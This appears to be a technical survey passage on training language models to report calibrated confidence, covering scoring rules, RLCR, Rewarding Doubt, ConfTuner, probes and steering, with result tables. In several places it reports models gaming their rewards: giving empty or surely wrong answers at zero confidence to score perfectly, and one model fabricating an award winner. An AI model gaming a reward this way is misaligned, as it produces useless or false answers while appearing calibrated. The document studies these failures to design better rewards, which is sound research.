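Developers can have the model answer every question and state the probability that its answer is right, instead of rewarding it for abstaining. The model then cannot overuse "I don't know", and users can later choose their own confidence threshold for accepting an answer. The difficulty is finding a reward that makes the model report its true chance of being right without making its answers worse.

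### Why an honest report scores best

A *scoring rule* turns a stated probability and an outcome into a score. Glenn Brier proposed the best-known one in 1950 for weather forecasts. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated confidence *q* and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better. An answer given at 80% confidence scores 0.04 if it is right and 0.64 if it is wrong.

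If the true chance of being right is *p*, the expected Brier score is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The last term doesn't depend on *q*, and (*q* − *p*)² is zero only when *q* = *p*, so the best report is the true probability.

A scoring rule with this property is called *proper*. Many reasonable-looking rules lack it, including one that penalizes the gap itself instead of its square. Under that rule, a model that is right 70% of the time has an average gap of 0.42 if it reports 70% but only 0.30 if it reports 100%, so training would push it to exaggerate its confidence.

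The logarithmic score is also proper. It gives ln *q* for a right answer and ln(1 − *q*) for a wrong one, and higher is better. It penalizes confident wrong answers far more heavily than the Brier score does. For a wrong answer at 99% confidence, the penalty is 0.98 under the Brier score and 4.6 under the logarithmic score. At 100% confidence, the logarithmic penalty is infinite.

### Why calibration is a bad goal on its own

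Kalai and colleagues illustrate the limits of calibration with a model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence. That model also gets a perfect Brier score. If a model honestly states its chance *p* of being correct, its expected Brier score is *p*(1 − *p*), where lower is better. This is 0.25 when *p* is 50%, 0.16 when *p* is 20% and zero when the answer is surely wrong. On any question where its chance is below 50%, the model can therefore improve its score by giving an answer that is less likely to be correct and honestly stating the lower chance.

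Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) observed this in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. They took a Qwen2.5-7B model that ordinary reinforcement learning had already made better at answering questions and trained it further with the Brier score as the only reward. Its accuracy fell to 0%, but its calibration was perfect because it wrote empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0.

### Adding a point for a right answer

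Their remedy is *reinforcement learning with calibration rewards* (RLCR), which adds one point for a right answer:

reward = (1 if right, 0 if wrong) − (*q* − outcome)²

An honest report earns *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*² on average. This rises with *p*, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability.

The same trick fails with the logarithmic score. The table compares an honest answer that has a 30% chance of being right with an answer that is certain to be wrong and is given 0% confidence.

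| Score added to the point for a right answer | Honest answer, if right | Honest answer, if wrong | Honest answer, on average | Surely wrong answer at 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Logarithmic | −0.20 | −0.36 | −0.31 | 0 |

Under the logarithmic score, the surely wrong answer earns more on average than any honest answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right. Making a right answer worth more points narrows this range but never removes it. Damani and colleagues prove that, at any confidence *q*, the points for a right answer must be at least the penalty for being right minus the penalty for being wrong. For the Brier score this difference is (1 − *q*)² − *q*² = 1 − 2*q*, which is at most 1. For the logarithmic score it is ln((1 − *q*)/*q*), which grows without limit as *q* approaches zero.

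They tested this with a guessing game. The model saw up to five draws from five options with hidden probabilities and had to predict the next draw. It could also answer −1, which was never right, with a confidence of 0. After training with the logarithmic score, Qwen2.5-7B answered −1 almost every time and got nothing right. With the Brier score, it predicted 34.4% of the draws correctly.

The logarithmic version did not collapse on real questions. It got 59.5% of HotpotQA questions right, compared with 62.1% for the Brier version, and its calibration was slightly worse. The researchers suggest that the outcome depends on the data and model size. The game also made the escape unusually easy to find, because the prompt offered an answer that was certain to be wrong and the model's best guess was usually unlikely to be right.

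The abstention rewards in the earlier sections each train a model for one answer threshold, while the RLCR reward trains it for all thresholds with equal weight. Suppose that, for a threshold *t*, a right answer scores 1 − *t*, a wrong one −*t* and an abstention 0, and that the model answers whenever its stated confidence is at least *t*. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) shows that averaging this score over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives exactly half the RLCR reward.

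### How much a right answer should be worth

Che and colleagues argue that one point for a right answer is not quite enough. If a right answer earns α points, a model that honestly reports its chance *p* of being right earns (α − 1)*p* + *p*² on average. With α = 1, this reduces to *p*², which barely rises when *p* is near zero. A model that always fails on some type of question, and says so, gains only 0.0001 points by raising its chance of being right from 0% to 1%. With α = 2, it gains about 0.01. They therefore recommend any α above 1.

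They used a weight of 2 on the same kind of question mix that had made their abstention-trained models decline everything. Over three runs, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy rose from 43% to 69% and its Brier score improved from 0.27 to 0.22. A single run with Qwen2.5-7B ended at 94% accuracy and a Brier score of 0.05. These results support training confidence instead of abstention, but the researchers compared them with abstention training, so the results don't show how much the extra weight helped. The researchers read confidence from the model's internal state with a small linear predictor, and they acknowledge that they haven't tested confidence stated in words.

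### Training on questions with missing evidence

The main RLCR experiment used the base version of Qwen2.5-7B and 20,000 questions adapted from HotpotQA. Each question came with eight paragraphs, and answering it required facts from two of them. The researchers left both key paragraphs in a third of the questions, removed one from another third, and removed both from the rest, so some questions warranted more confidence than others. For each question, the model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and a confidence between 0 and 1.

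The researchers trained with GRPO, using 32 responses per question. They left out its division by the standard deviation, which cancels the designed penalty in some abstention training. Unlike an ordinary right-or-wrong reward, RLCR lets the model learn from a group in which every answer is wrong, as long as the stated confidences differ. Four wrong answers at 90%, 80%, 80% and 30% earn −0.81, −0.64, −0.64 and −0.09, so the update favours the least confident one.

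They compared RLCR with several ways of getting a confidence out of a model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning:

- They asked the model for a number after its answer.
- They trained a second copy of Qwen2.5-7B as a classifier to predict whether the answer was right. One version used a logarithmic loss and another used a Brier loss.
- They trained a linear probe, a much simpler predictor, on the model's internal state.
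- They took the average probability that the model had assigned to the words of its answer.

In each cell of the table, the first figure is for 1,000 HotpotQA questions with both key paragraphs present, and the second is the average over six other question sets. The *calibration error* is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across ten bins of answers grouped by confidence, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. AUROC is the probability that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

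| Method (HotpotQA / other sets) | Right | Calibration error | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% / 53.3% | 0.53 / 0.40 | 0.53 / 0.41 | 0.54 / 0.54 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 63.0% / 53.9% | 0.37 / 0.46 | 0.37 / 0.46 | 0.50 / 0.50 |
| + classifier, logarithmic loss | 63.0% / 53.9% | 0.07 / 0.24 | 0.22 / 0.27 | 0.66 / 0.58 |
| + classifier, Brier loss | 63.0% / 53.9% | 0.09 / 0.33 | 0.22 / 0.32 | 0.65 / 0.60 |
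| + linear probe | 63.0% / 53.9% | 0.10 / 0.38 | 0.24 / 0.38 | 0.55 / 0.53 |
| + answer probability | 63.0% / 53.9% | 0.36 / 0.42 | 0.36 / 0.42 | 0.72 / 0.60 |
| RLCR | 62.1% / 56.2% | 0.03 / 0.21 | 0.21 / 0.21 | 0.69 / 0.68 |

RLCR cut the calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.03, and its accuracy was within the margin of error of ordinary reinforcement learning. Most of the improvement came from no longer claiming certainty. The ordinary model got 37% of the questions wrong but stated close to 100% confidence on nearly every question, so its calibration error was also 0.37. A model that stated 62% confidence every time would have had a calibration error near zero and a Brier score of about 0.235, not far from RLCR's 0.21. The rest of the improvement came from telling right answers from wrong ones, which RLCR did moderately well. It did this better on held-out questions with missing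 paragraphs, where its AUROC was 0.80.

The classifiers are a fairer comparison than the ordinary model, which had never learned to state a confidence. On HotpotQA they came close to RLCR, though they require running a second 7-billion-parameter model. RLCR's lead was clearer on the other question sets.

The researchers also trained a model with an abstention reward of 0.5, halfway between the rewards for wrong and right answers. They then told it never to abstain and asked for its confidence. Its calibration error was 0.31 on HotpotQA and 0.35 elsewhere. This shows that learning when to abstain doesn't teach a model to give accurate probabilities. The test didn't measure how well the model abstains, since it was told not to.

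Part of RLCR's benefit came from the written analysis. Without it, the calibration error on HotpotQA rose to 0.09, but the average response fell from 249 to 113 tokens. Asking the ordinary model to write the same kind of analysis lowered its error only from 0.37 to 0.34, so the reward mattered much more than the instruction.

The method also worked on two other models, though less well on the newer one, Qwen3-8B. With OLMo-2-7B, the error on HotpotQA was 0.09, compared with 0.38 after ordinary reinforcement learning. With Qwen3-8B, it was 0.23, compared with 0.36.

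RLCR trains the model to state the chance that the grader will accept its answer, which can differ from the chance that the answer is true. In one example, the reference answer for the actor Jacques Sernas's nationality was "Lithuanian-born French", and the model answered "French" with 40% confidence. The grader accepted only exact matches, so low confidence was right for training purposes, even though most people would call the answer at least partly correct.

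### Calibration on unfamiliar questions

The average calibration error of 0.21 outside HotpotQA hides large differences between question sets.

| Question set | RLCR: right | RLCR: calibration error | Ordinary reinforcement learning: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 12.1% | 0.34 | 0.88 |
| GPQA | 41.5% | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| MATH-500 | 45.4% | 0.19 | 0.61 |
| TriviaQA | 60.8% | 0.06 | 0.38 |
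| GSM8K | 86.3% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.3% | 0.30 | 0.09 |

RLCR did best on TriviaQA, where the model's accuracy was close to its accuracy on HotpotQA. It was overconfident on SimpleQA, the hardest set, and underconfident on CommonsenseQA, the easiest. The figures imply that its average confidence was roughly 46% on SimpleQA and 61% on CommonsenseQA, while its accuracy was 12% and 91%. The model had apparently learned a typical level of confidence from its training questions and adjusted it too little on other sets. The ordinary model looks well calibrated on CommonsenseQA only because it gives near-certain confidence on every set and is right about 91% of the time on this one.

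Lower confidence doesn't remove fabrication either. When asked who won the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018, the RLCR model named a Dr. David W. Schiedek with 25% confidence, and the ordinary model named Laurence C. Smith with 100% confidence. The winner was Annick Bricaud. The RLCR model's analysis also stated that the society's website had no information about the winner, which the model had no way of checking. The reward covers the answer and the confidence, so it doesn't directly penalize false statements in the analysis.

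The researchers also sampled many answers to the same question and added up the average confidence of each distinct answer. Only one answer can be right, so the total shouldn't exceed 100%. On HotpotQA the totals were close to 100%, but on unfamiliar questions they were often higher, which means the model gave high confidence to answers that contradict each other. The totals were still much lower than those of the ordinary model.

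### Mathematics, and a warm-up that cost accuracy

For the mathematics runs, Damani and colleagues trained the same base model on 15,000 problems with numerical answers, which a program can grade almost without error. They tested it on three mathematics datasets and five from other subjects.

| Method | Mathematics: right | AUROC | Calibration error | Other subjects: right | AUROC | Calibration error |
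|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 56.1% | 0.56 | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 72.9% | 0.47 | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| + classifier, Brier loss | 72.9% | 0.78 | 0.10 | 52.5% | 0.57 | 0.27 |
| RLCR | 72.7% | 0.67 | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| RLCR after warm-up | 72.2% | 0.78 | 0.08 | 43.8% | 0.66 | 0.18 |

Here the classifier separated right answers from wrong ones better than RLCR did. One reason may be that RLCR's written analyses were vague and seldom mentioned particular steps of the solution. To improve them, the researchers first fine-tuned the model on 500 of the base model's solutions, each followed by an analysis from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. This supervised warm-up raised the AUROC on mathematics to 0.78, but accuracy on other subjects fell from 50.9% to 43.8%.

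The researchers suspected that the warm-up had made the model forget what it knew, but when they read its replies, they found that it often reached the right answer in its reasoning and then put an unrelated number in the space for the final answer. They added an instruction to the prompt not to write arbitrary numbers there for non-mathematical questions, and accuracy recovered to 49.8%. Most of the loss therefore came from a formatting habit the model had learned while training on mathematics. With the new prompt, the calibration error on other subjects rose slightly, from 0.18 to 0.21, but remained below the 0.25 of RLCR without the warm-up.

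### Holding the answer fixed

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) uses the logarithmic score with no point for a right answer. Used alone, this reward could teach a model to give answers that are surely wrong and state 0% confidence. The method avoids this by separating the answer from the confidence rating. The model first writes an answer, which becomes part of the prompt. It then writes a confidence from 0 to 10, and the reward changes only the probabilities of the confidence tokens. Because the answer is already fixed, the model can improve its score only by reporting the chance of being right more accurately.

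This also means that the training can't improve the answers. The answers could still change as a side effect, because the same weights produce both the answer and the confidence, but accuracy on TriviaQA was 63.1% both before and after training.

To avoid infinite penalties, the researchers limit the confidence to between 0.001 and 0.999 when they compute the score. A wrong answer at 10 out of 10 then costs 6.9 before rescaling, compared with 2.3 at 9 out of 10, while a right answer gains only about 0.1 from the higher number. The model should therefore state 10 only if it is more than about 98% sure. (The formula in the paper's appendix clips the wrong end for wrong answers, which would leave the penalty at full confidence infinite. Anyone implementing the method should follow the description in the main text.)

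Reinforcement learning on TriviaQA reduced Llama-3-8B-Instruct's calibration error from 0.346 to 0.023 and raised its AUROC from 0.59 to 0.86. A separate predictor trained on the model's internal state had a slightly lower calibration error, 0.019, but a lower AUROC, 0.82. Sampling ten answers and measuring how well they agreed gave a calibration error of 0.113 and an AUROC of 0.82, and required much more computation per question.

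Among the other models, the calibration error fell to 0.026 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.092 for Gemma-2-9B, but only to 0.130 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.148 for Qwen2.5-3B. All four improved considerably, and their accuracy changed by less than two percentage points.

Training on QAMPARI, a set of questions with several right answers, lowered the calibration error from 0.532 to 0.082, with the model giving a confidence for each answer. Transfer to new subjects was uneven, as it was with RLCR. After Llama-3-8B was trained on TriviaQA, its calibration error fell from 0.448 to 0.115 on MedQA's medical questions but stayed at about 0.29 on CommonsenseQA. Its AUROC rose on both sets, to 0.66 and 0.64, so its confidence better separated right answers from wrong ones, even on CommonsenseQA, where its average confidence was still wrong.

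Damani and colleagues tried a similar design with the Brier score. They started from their ordinary reinforcement-learning model and trained only the analysis and the confidence. Accuracy stayed at 62.0%, which confirms that fixing the answer prevents the collapse. However, the calibration error was 0.08, compared with 0.03 for RLCR, and the AUROC was only 0.53, compared with 0.69. They suggest that the starting model's replies may have lost too much variety, and that learning to answer and learning to judge the answer may help each other. Their test can't separate these explanations, because the RLCR model started from the base model.

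### When stated confidence barely moves

Reinforcement learning can only compare confidences that the model states. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled ten responses per question from three recent open models. Fewer than 5% of the responses gave a confidence below 50%, and the wrong answers clustered at the same few high values as the right ones.

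Their analysis shows that the update for each confidence value is proportional to how often the model outputs it. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being right, but gives its confidence as 95% in 99 of 100 responses and as 30% in the other. The push towards 30% is then about 25 times weaker than if it gave each value half the time. A rare confidence value is hard to reinforce for the same reason as a rare abstention.

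*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes an attempt to train Qwen3-14B on TriviaQA with an RLCR-style reward. Over 437 steps, average confidence stayed between 91% and 93%, while accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. The researchers had done little tuning and say the runs show only that calibration did not emerge easily in their setting.

Wang and colleagues address the problem with a supervised warm-up that teaches the model to use the whole range of confidence levels. They sample 50 responses to each question and set each response's target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the response's outcome, which is 100% if it is right and 0% if it is wrong. For a question that the model gets right 40% of the time, a right answer gets a target of 70% and a wrong one 20%. They balance the examples so that every target appears equally often, and train the model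 to imitate the reasoning only in responses with right answers.

They then trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with several calibration rewards, with and without the warm-up. One came from *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), which argues that updates for accuracy conflict with updates for calibration, and therefore gives the reasoning tokens and the confidence tokens separate rewards. RLCR's proof doesn't rule out such a conflict, because it concerns the best final behaviour and not the training process that leads to it. The table gives averages over eight mathematics datasets and eight others.

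| Training | Mathematics: right | AUROC | Calibration error | Other sets: right | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 64.2% | 0.73 | 0.32 | 43.9% | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| RLCR | 65.3% | 0.82 | 0.14 | 44.0% | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| Rewarding Doubt | 65.6% | 0.81 | 0.17 | 43.7% | 0.70 | 0.24 |
| Separate rewards | 64.7% | 0.78 | 0.12 | 44.0% | 0.68 | 0.32 |
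| RLCR after warm-up | 67.2% | 0.86 | 0.09 | 45.7% | 0.71 | 0.18 |
| Rewarding Doubt after warm-up | 67.6% | 0.87 | 0.14 | 45.6% | 0.74 | 0.19 |
| Separate rewards after warm-up | 64.8% | 0.85 | 0.10 | 44.8% | 0.73 | 0.17 |

All three calibration rewards beat ordinary reinforcement learning without noticeably lowering accuracy, which is useful confirmation because the group that tested them invented none of them. The differences between the three are small and their ranking changes from column to column, so these results don't show whether it is better to train answers and confidence together or separately. The remaining errors are much larger than the 0.02 to 0.03 in the original papers' best results, although the models and questions differ.

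The warm-up helped more than the choice of reward did. Unlike the one Damani and colleagues used, it didn't lower accuracy on other subjects, possibly because the model learned from its own right answers rather than another model's analyses. Wang's group had an interest in showing that the methods fall short on their own, but the warm-up lowered the calibration error of all three on both groups of question sets. A model trained on mathematics still had a calibration error of at least 0.17 on other subjects.

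## Supervised calibration losses and where to read confidence

Reinforcement learning trains a model's stated confidence by sampling numbers and rewarding the better ones. Developers can also fine-tune the model to state its confidence, using a loss that directly covers every number it might have written. Confidence can be read from places other than the written number, and different readings for the same answer often differ.

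### Four ways to read confidence

The simplest *readout* of a model's confidence is a number, or a phrase such as "highly likely", that the model writes. Another is the probability the model gives to a particular token, such as the letter of its answer to a multiple-choice question. For other questions, developers can use a method called P(True), in which they show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and read the probability of the word "True".

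A linear probe uses the model's activations, the internal values it computes while processing text, to estimate whether an answer is correct. A separate classifier makes the same estimate from the question and the answer.

| Readout | Needed for training | Needed in use |
|---|---|---|
| Written number | Correctness labels and the ability to fine-tune the model | The text of the reply |
| Token probability | Nothing, or some labelled answers to rescale it | The model's token probabilities, plus a short extra query for P(True) |
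| Probe | Correctness labels and the model's activations | The activations, with almost no extra computation |
| Separate classifier | Correctness labels and a second model to train | The text of the reply, and a run of the second model |

Someone who uses a commercial model through a website usually sees only text, so they can't use a probe and often can't get token probabilities either. This is the main practical argument for training the confidence number the model writes.

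Training models to report confidence goes back to two papers from 2022. In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans fine-tuned a model to state its confidence, using its average accuracy on similar questions as the target. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath and colleagues introduced P(True) and trained models to predict whether they knew an answer before proposing one.

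Confidence stated before answering and confidence in a finished answer are different quantities. Suppose the right answer is 1912, and a model gives it in six of ten attempts and a different wrong year in each of the other four. Before answering, its chance of being right is 60%. Once it has written an answer, a good readout should give "1912" a higher confidence than any of the wrong years. A prompt printed in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) elicits confidence in a finished answer by showing the model the question, its earlier answer, and ten labels from "No chance" (0 to 10%) to "Almost certain" (90 to 100%). Confidence before answering is useful for deciding whether to start a resource-intensive search or calculation, but it can't distinguish a right answer from a wrong one to the same question.

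### ConfTuner's loss

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, a paper from the NeurIPS machine learning conference, adapted the Brier score to the way language models produce numbers. The model answers a question and writes "Confidence:". At that point it has a probability for every possible next token. The method keeps only the tokens for 0 to *N* and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. *N* was 100 for Llama-3.1-8B and 9 for the other two models. If *q*ᵢ is the rescaled probability of token *i*, and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the loss is

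loss = Σ *q*ᵢ (*y* − *i*/*N*)²

This is the average Brier score the model would get if it wrote its confidence many times.

With three tokens, for 0%, 50% and 100%, suppose the model gives them probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. The loss is then

- 0.1 × 0² + 0.2 × 0.5² + 0.7 × 1² = 0.75 if the answer is wrong
- 0.1 × 1² + 0.2 × 0.5² + 0.7 × 0² = 0.15 if the answer is right

After a wrong answer, training moves probability from the 100% token to the two lower tokens, and after a right answer it does the opposite. If the model gets questions of this kind right 60% of the time, the average loss is 0.6 if it always writes 0%, 0.25 if it always writes 50%, and 0.4 if it always writes 100%. The average loss is therefore lowest when all the probability is on 50%, the token closest to 60%. Li and colleagues prove that, for any *N*, the average loss is lowest when all the probability is on the token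 closest to the model's accuracy.

Because the Brier score is proper, labels of right and wrong are enough to teach a model to state 60% confidence when it is right 60% of the time. With the ordinary fine-tuning loss, developers might use "100%" as the target after right answers and "0%" after wrong ones. The same model would then learn to give "100%" a probability of 0.6 and "0%" a probability of 0.4, and it would write "100%" whenever it chose its most likely token. To make it write 60%, developers would have to supply 60% as the target, as Lin's group did with averages over similar questions. Li and colleagues object that such averages treat every question in a group as equally hard, and that estimating a target for each question from repeated samples is slow and noisy. Their own method needs one graded answer per question, and 2,000 such answers were enough.

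### What ConfTuner changed

They trained three open models on HotpotQA and tested them on it and on four other question sets.

| Model | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Calibration error, all five sets | AUROC, all five sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 → 0.04 | 0.28 → 0.11 | 0.59 → 0.67 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.68 → 0.10 | 0.44 → 0.19 | 0.52 → 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.63 → 0.42 | 0.38 → 0.29 | 0.62 → 0.69 |

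Averaged over the five datasets, ConfTuner beat two earlier training methods and a method that averages several prompted estimates. However, it lowered Llama's accuracy on HotpotQA from 36.2% to 33.2%, and all three models lost between 3 and 6 points on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need several steps of reasoning. As with the calibration rewards, results depended on the training subject. When Li's group trained Llama on school mathematics instead, its calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.23.

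They also compared several readouts for Llama. The figures are averages over the same five sets.

| Readout | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Written number, untrained | 0.59 | 0.28 |
| P(True), untrained | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| Linear layer trained on the final activations | 0.66 | 0.13 |
| Written number after ConfTuner | 0.67 | 0.11 |
| The same, stated before the answer | 0.64 | 0.18 |

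P(True) needed no training, yet it ranked right answers above wrong ones almost as well as the trained number did, and much better on TriviaQA (0.77 against 0.68). Its calibration was poor, but the researchers didn't try rescaling it, which would have needed some labelled answers but no fine-tuning. So for a developer who can see token probabilities, ConfTuner's advantage over P(True) may be small. The linear layer, which is in effect a probe, also came close. Damani and colleagues' classifiers also did about as well as their trained number, at least on familiar questions.

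Stating the confidence before the answer made both measures worse. Li and colleagues conclude that the answer's activations carry information about whether it is right. However, they had trained the model to state its confidence after the answer and reversed the order only in the test, so part of the decline may come from the unfamiliar format. The order made almost no difference to the untrained model's AUROC.

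A model trained this way can also serve as a classifier for another model's answers. Li's group trained Llama to rate answers from GPT-4o, a closed model. Llama's ratings had an average calibration error of 0.10 and an AUROC of 0.63, compared with 0.16 and 0.59 for GPT-4o's own ratings. Averaging GPT-4o's ratings over three prompts gave an AUROC of 0.64, slightly better than Llama's, but the calibration error was still 0.15.

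### Confidence values a model rarely writes

ConfTuner worked least well on Qwen, which got 29% of the HotpotQA questions right and still had a calibration error of 0.42. One possible reason lies in the loss itself. Its push on each confidence token is

*q*ᵢ × (average loss over all tokens − loss of token *i*)

Wang and colleagues derived the same expression for reinforcement learning. ConfTuner removes the randomness of sampling by counting every token each time, but the factor *q*ᵢ still weakens the push towards values the model considers unlikely. If a model gives "95%" a probability of 0.99 and "30%" a probability of 0.01, the push towards "30%" after a wrong answer is only about 0.008. Ordinary fine-tuning with "30%" as the target would give a push of 0.99, because its push is stronger the less likely the target is. This probably explains why Wang's supervised warm-up, which uses the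 ordinary loss on evenly spread targets, helped so much. Li and colleagues didn't test whether it also explains Qwen's result.

Calibration error can fall without the model's confidence getting better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. When Wang's group trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR and no warm-up, calibration error fell but AUROC didn't improve, because the model only shifted probability among a few high confidence values. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath than on the easier MATH-500, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. A developer who reads confidence from the number the model writes should therefore check how many different values it uses and whether they are lower on harder questions. Token probabilities and probes can take any value, so they don't have this particular limitation.

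### Confidence that collapses to the extremes

Fine-tuning with the Brier loss alone can also push confidence towards both extremes, even on questions where confidence of about 50% would be right. Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026) found this in *Just how sure are you?*, when they trained two small models, MedGemma-4B and Qwen2-VL-7B, to answer multiple-choice questions about medical images.

The labels may contribute to the collapse, though they don't fully explain it. A model that fits each training answer closely gets its lowest loss by stating 100% for right answers and 0% for wrong ones. Averaging several attempts only partly helps. In the data for Wang and colleagues' warm-up, 61% of the initial targets were exactly 0 or 1, even with 50 attempts per question.

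Senoglu and colleagues' loss has four terms. The Brier term resembles ConfTuner's, but its target is the share of ten sampled answers that were right, so this method needs more grading. The *anchor* term penalises the squared distance between the stated confidence and 50%. The *alignment* term uses four versions of each question, combining the real image or a black one with the original or altered answer options. It penalises the model if its confidence and accuracy change by different amounts between versions. For example, if a model is right 90% of the time with the real image and 30% with the black one, its confidence should drop by 60 points. If it drops by only 10, the penalty is (0.1 − 0.6)² = 0.25. The last term keeps the answers close to those of the original model.

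The anchor has a price. With weight λ on the Brier term and 1 − λ on the anchor, the two together are lowest at a confidence of

λ × accuracy + (1 − λ) × 50%

In the main MedGemma run, λ was 0.2. With these two terms alone, the loss is lowest at 60% confidence for a question the model always gets right and at 40% for one it always gets wrong, so the loss is no longer proper. The alignment term restores much of the difference in confidence between versions of the same question, but it doesn't correct the overall level of confidence.

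The results fit this. On OmniMedVQA, which MedGemma had trained on, its AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93, but its calibration error also rose, from 0.15 to 0.18. Averaged over three sets, MedGemma's calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.16, compared with 0.31 for the researchers' version of ConfTuner. Qwen2-VL's fell from 0.56 to 0.17, compared with 0.22 for ConfTuner. The comparison isn't quite fair, because ConfTuner trained without the altered versions of the questions. On MedXpertQA, whose expert-level questions the models got right 20% to 24% of the time, no method separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance.

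Removing the alignment term lowered MedGemma's AUROC on OmniMedVQA by about a fifth. Removing the term that protects the answers lowered its accuracy by 15 points on PMC-VQA, a dataset it hadn't trained on. These tests left the anchor in place, so the evidence for the anchor is weaker. That evidence is mainly a search over settings that included λ = 1, which means no anchor, and selected λ = 0.2.

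### Does the number follow correctness or commitment?

A model's written confidence score might reflect how ready it is to stand by its answer rather than how likely the answer is to be right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested this on eight models that had received no special calibration training for the experiment. Each model answered a question and rated its confidence in the answer. Later, it saw the answer again and decided whether to show it to a fictitious user or say "I don't know", a choice that was not mentioned in the first stage.

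Kumaran then measured how well the confidence predicted whether the answer was right and whether the model then committed to it. Averaged across all models, question sets and prompts, the AUROC was 0.16 higher for commitment than for correctness. The difference was about the same for models that reason at length before answering, such as Kimi K2, and for those that don't, such as GPT-4o.

For the four models that answered without long reasoning, Kumaran also measured the probability each model assigned to its chosen option and rescaled it using separate questions. The rescaled probability predicted correctness better than written confidence did, with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80 compared with 0.53 to 0.65 for the labelled scale. The two predicted commitment about equally well.

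If a model withholds answers whenever its written confidence is below some cut-off, that confidence will predict almost perfectly whether the model commits to an answer, even if it is a poor estimate of correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of the written confidence that the option probability could explain. The remainder still predicted commitment (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). Kumaran takes this as evidence of a separate component tied to commitment.

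That conclusion is stronger than the test supports. A model's estimate of its chances on a question may be wrong, and the same wrong estimate may shape both the number and the later decision. The leftover part would then predict the decision and not correctness, even if the number were the model's actual estimate of being right. Under either explanation, a user who sees "90%" from an untrained model learns more about what the model will do than about whether it is right.

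In Gemma 4 31B, a probe on the activations just after the answer predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94, but correctness with only 0.66. Just before the answer, the AUROCs were 0.68 and 0.53, which supports reading confidence after the answer. Combining the two written ratings with the option probability predicted correctness about as well as the probe did, which suggests that a probe isn't automatically better than other readouts.

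For models that answer multiple-choice questions directly, then, the option probability predicts correctness better than the written confidence does. For models that reason at length, the written confidence was better at separating right answers from wrong ones in four of seven comparisons. By the time such a model writes its answer, its reasoning has usually settled on one option, so the probability of that token reflects little of the earlier uncertainty.

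### Reading accuracy inside the model and correcting the number

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, are more optimistic about probes. They sampled 50 answers per question from models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and trained a probe on activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, to predict the share of right answers. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the probe explained up to 55% of the variation in that share on test questions.

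Kumaran's probe was near chance at that point. Part of the difference may come from the questions, because difficulty is often visible in a mathematics problem, one of the types Miao and Ungar used, but probably less so in short factual questions like Kumaran's. The probes also had different targets, since one predicted a success rate over many attempts and the other predicted whether a single answer was right.

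A second probe predicted the number the model would write, using a nearly unrelated pattern of activations. The cosine similarity between the two patterns, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, stayed below 0.04. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has accurate information about its chances but doesn't use it when writing a number. The low similarity is weaker evidence than it may seem, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly perpendicular. Stronger evidence is that the similarity between the directions for high confidence and high accuracy fell from as high as +0.26 when the model only rated its confidence to as low as −0.63 when it solved a problem and rated its confidence in the same reply.

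They call this the "Reasoning Contamination Effect". But their method section indicates that they took these activations at the end of the prompt too. If so, the model hadn't yet begun to reason, and the effect must come from the combined instruction. Li and colleagues found that confidence is better after the answer, but they trained their model on that format, so the two results don't contradict each other.

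Miao and Ungar's remedy is *steering*, which adds a chosen pattern to the model's activations while it writes. Adding more or less of the confidence pattern moved Llama-3.1-8B's average confidence on mathematics from 45% down to 18% or up to 86%. Their full method reads the accuracy estimate from the probe, then steers the model's written confidence to match it in a separate run. They report that this improved calibration by a factor of four to seven.

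Steering can't make the stated confidence more accurate than the probe that guides it. A developer with access to the activations could display the probe's estimate instead, so steering is worthwhile only if the model's own text has to include the number. The result is also a reason to train the model to state its confidence more accurately, since the information needed to do so seems to be available inside the model.

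### Training makes errors less confident

*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that training can do this. It used reinforcement learning with a reward equivalent to RLCR's, rather than a supervised loss.

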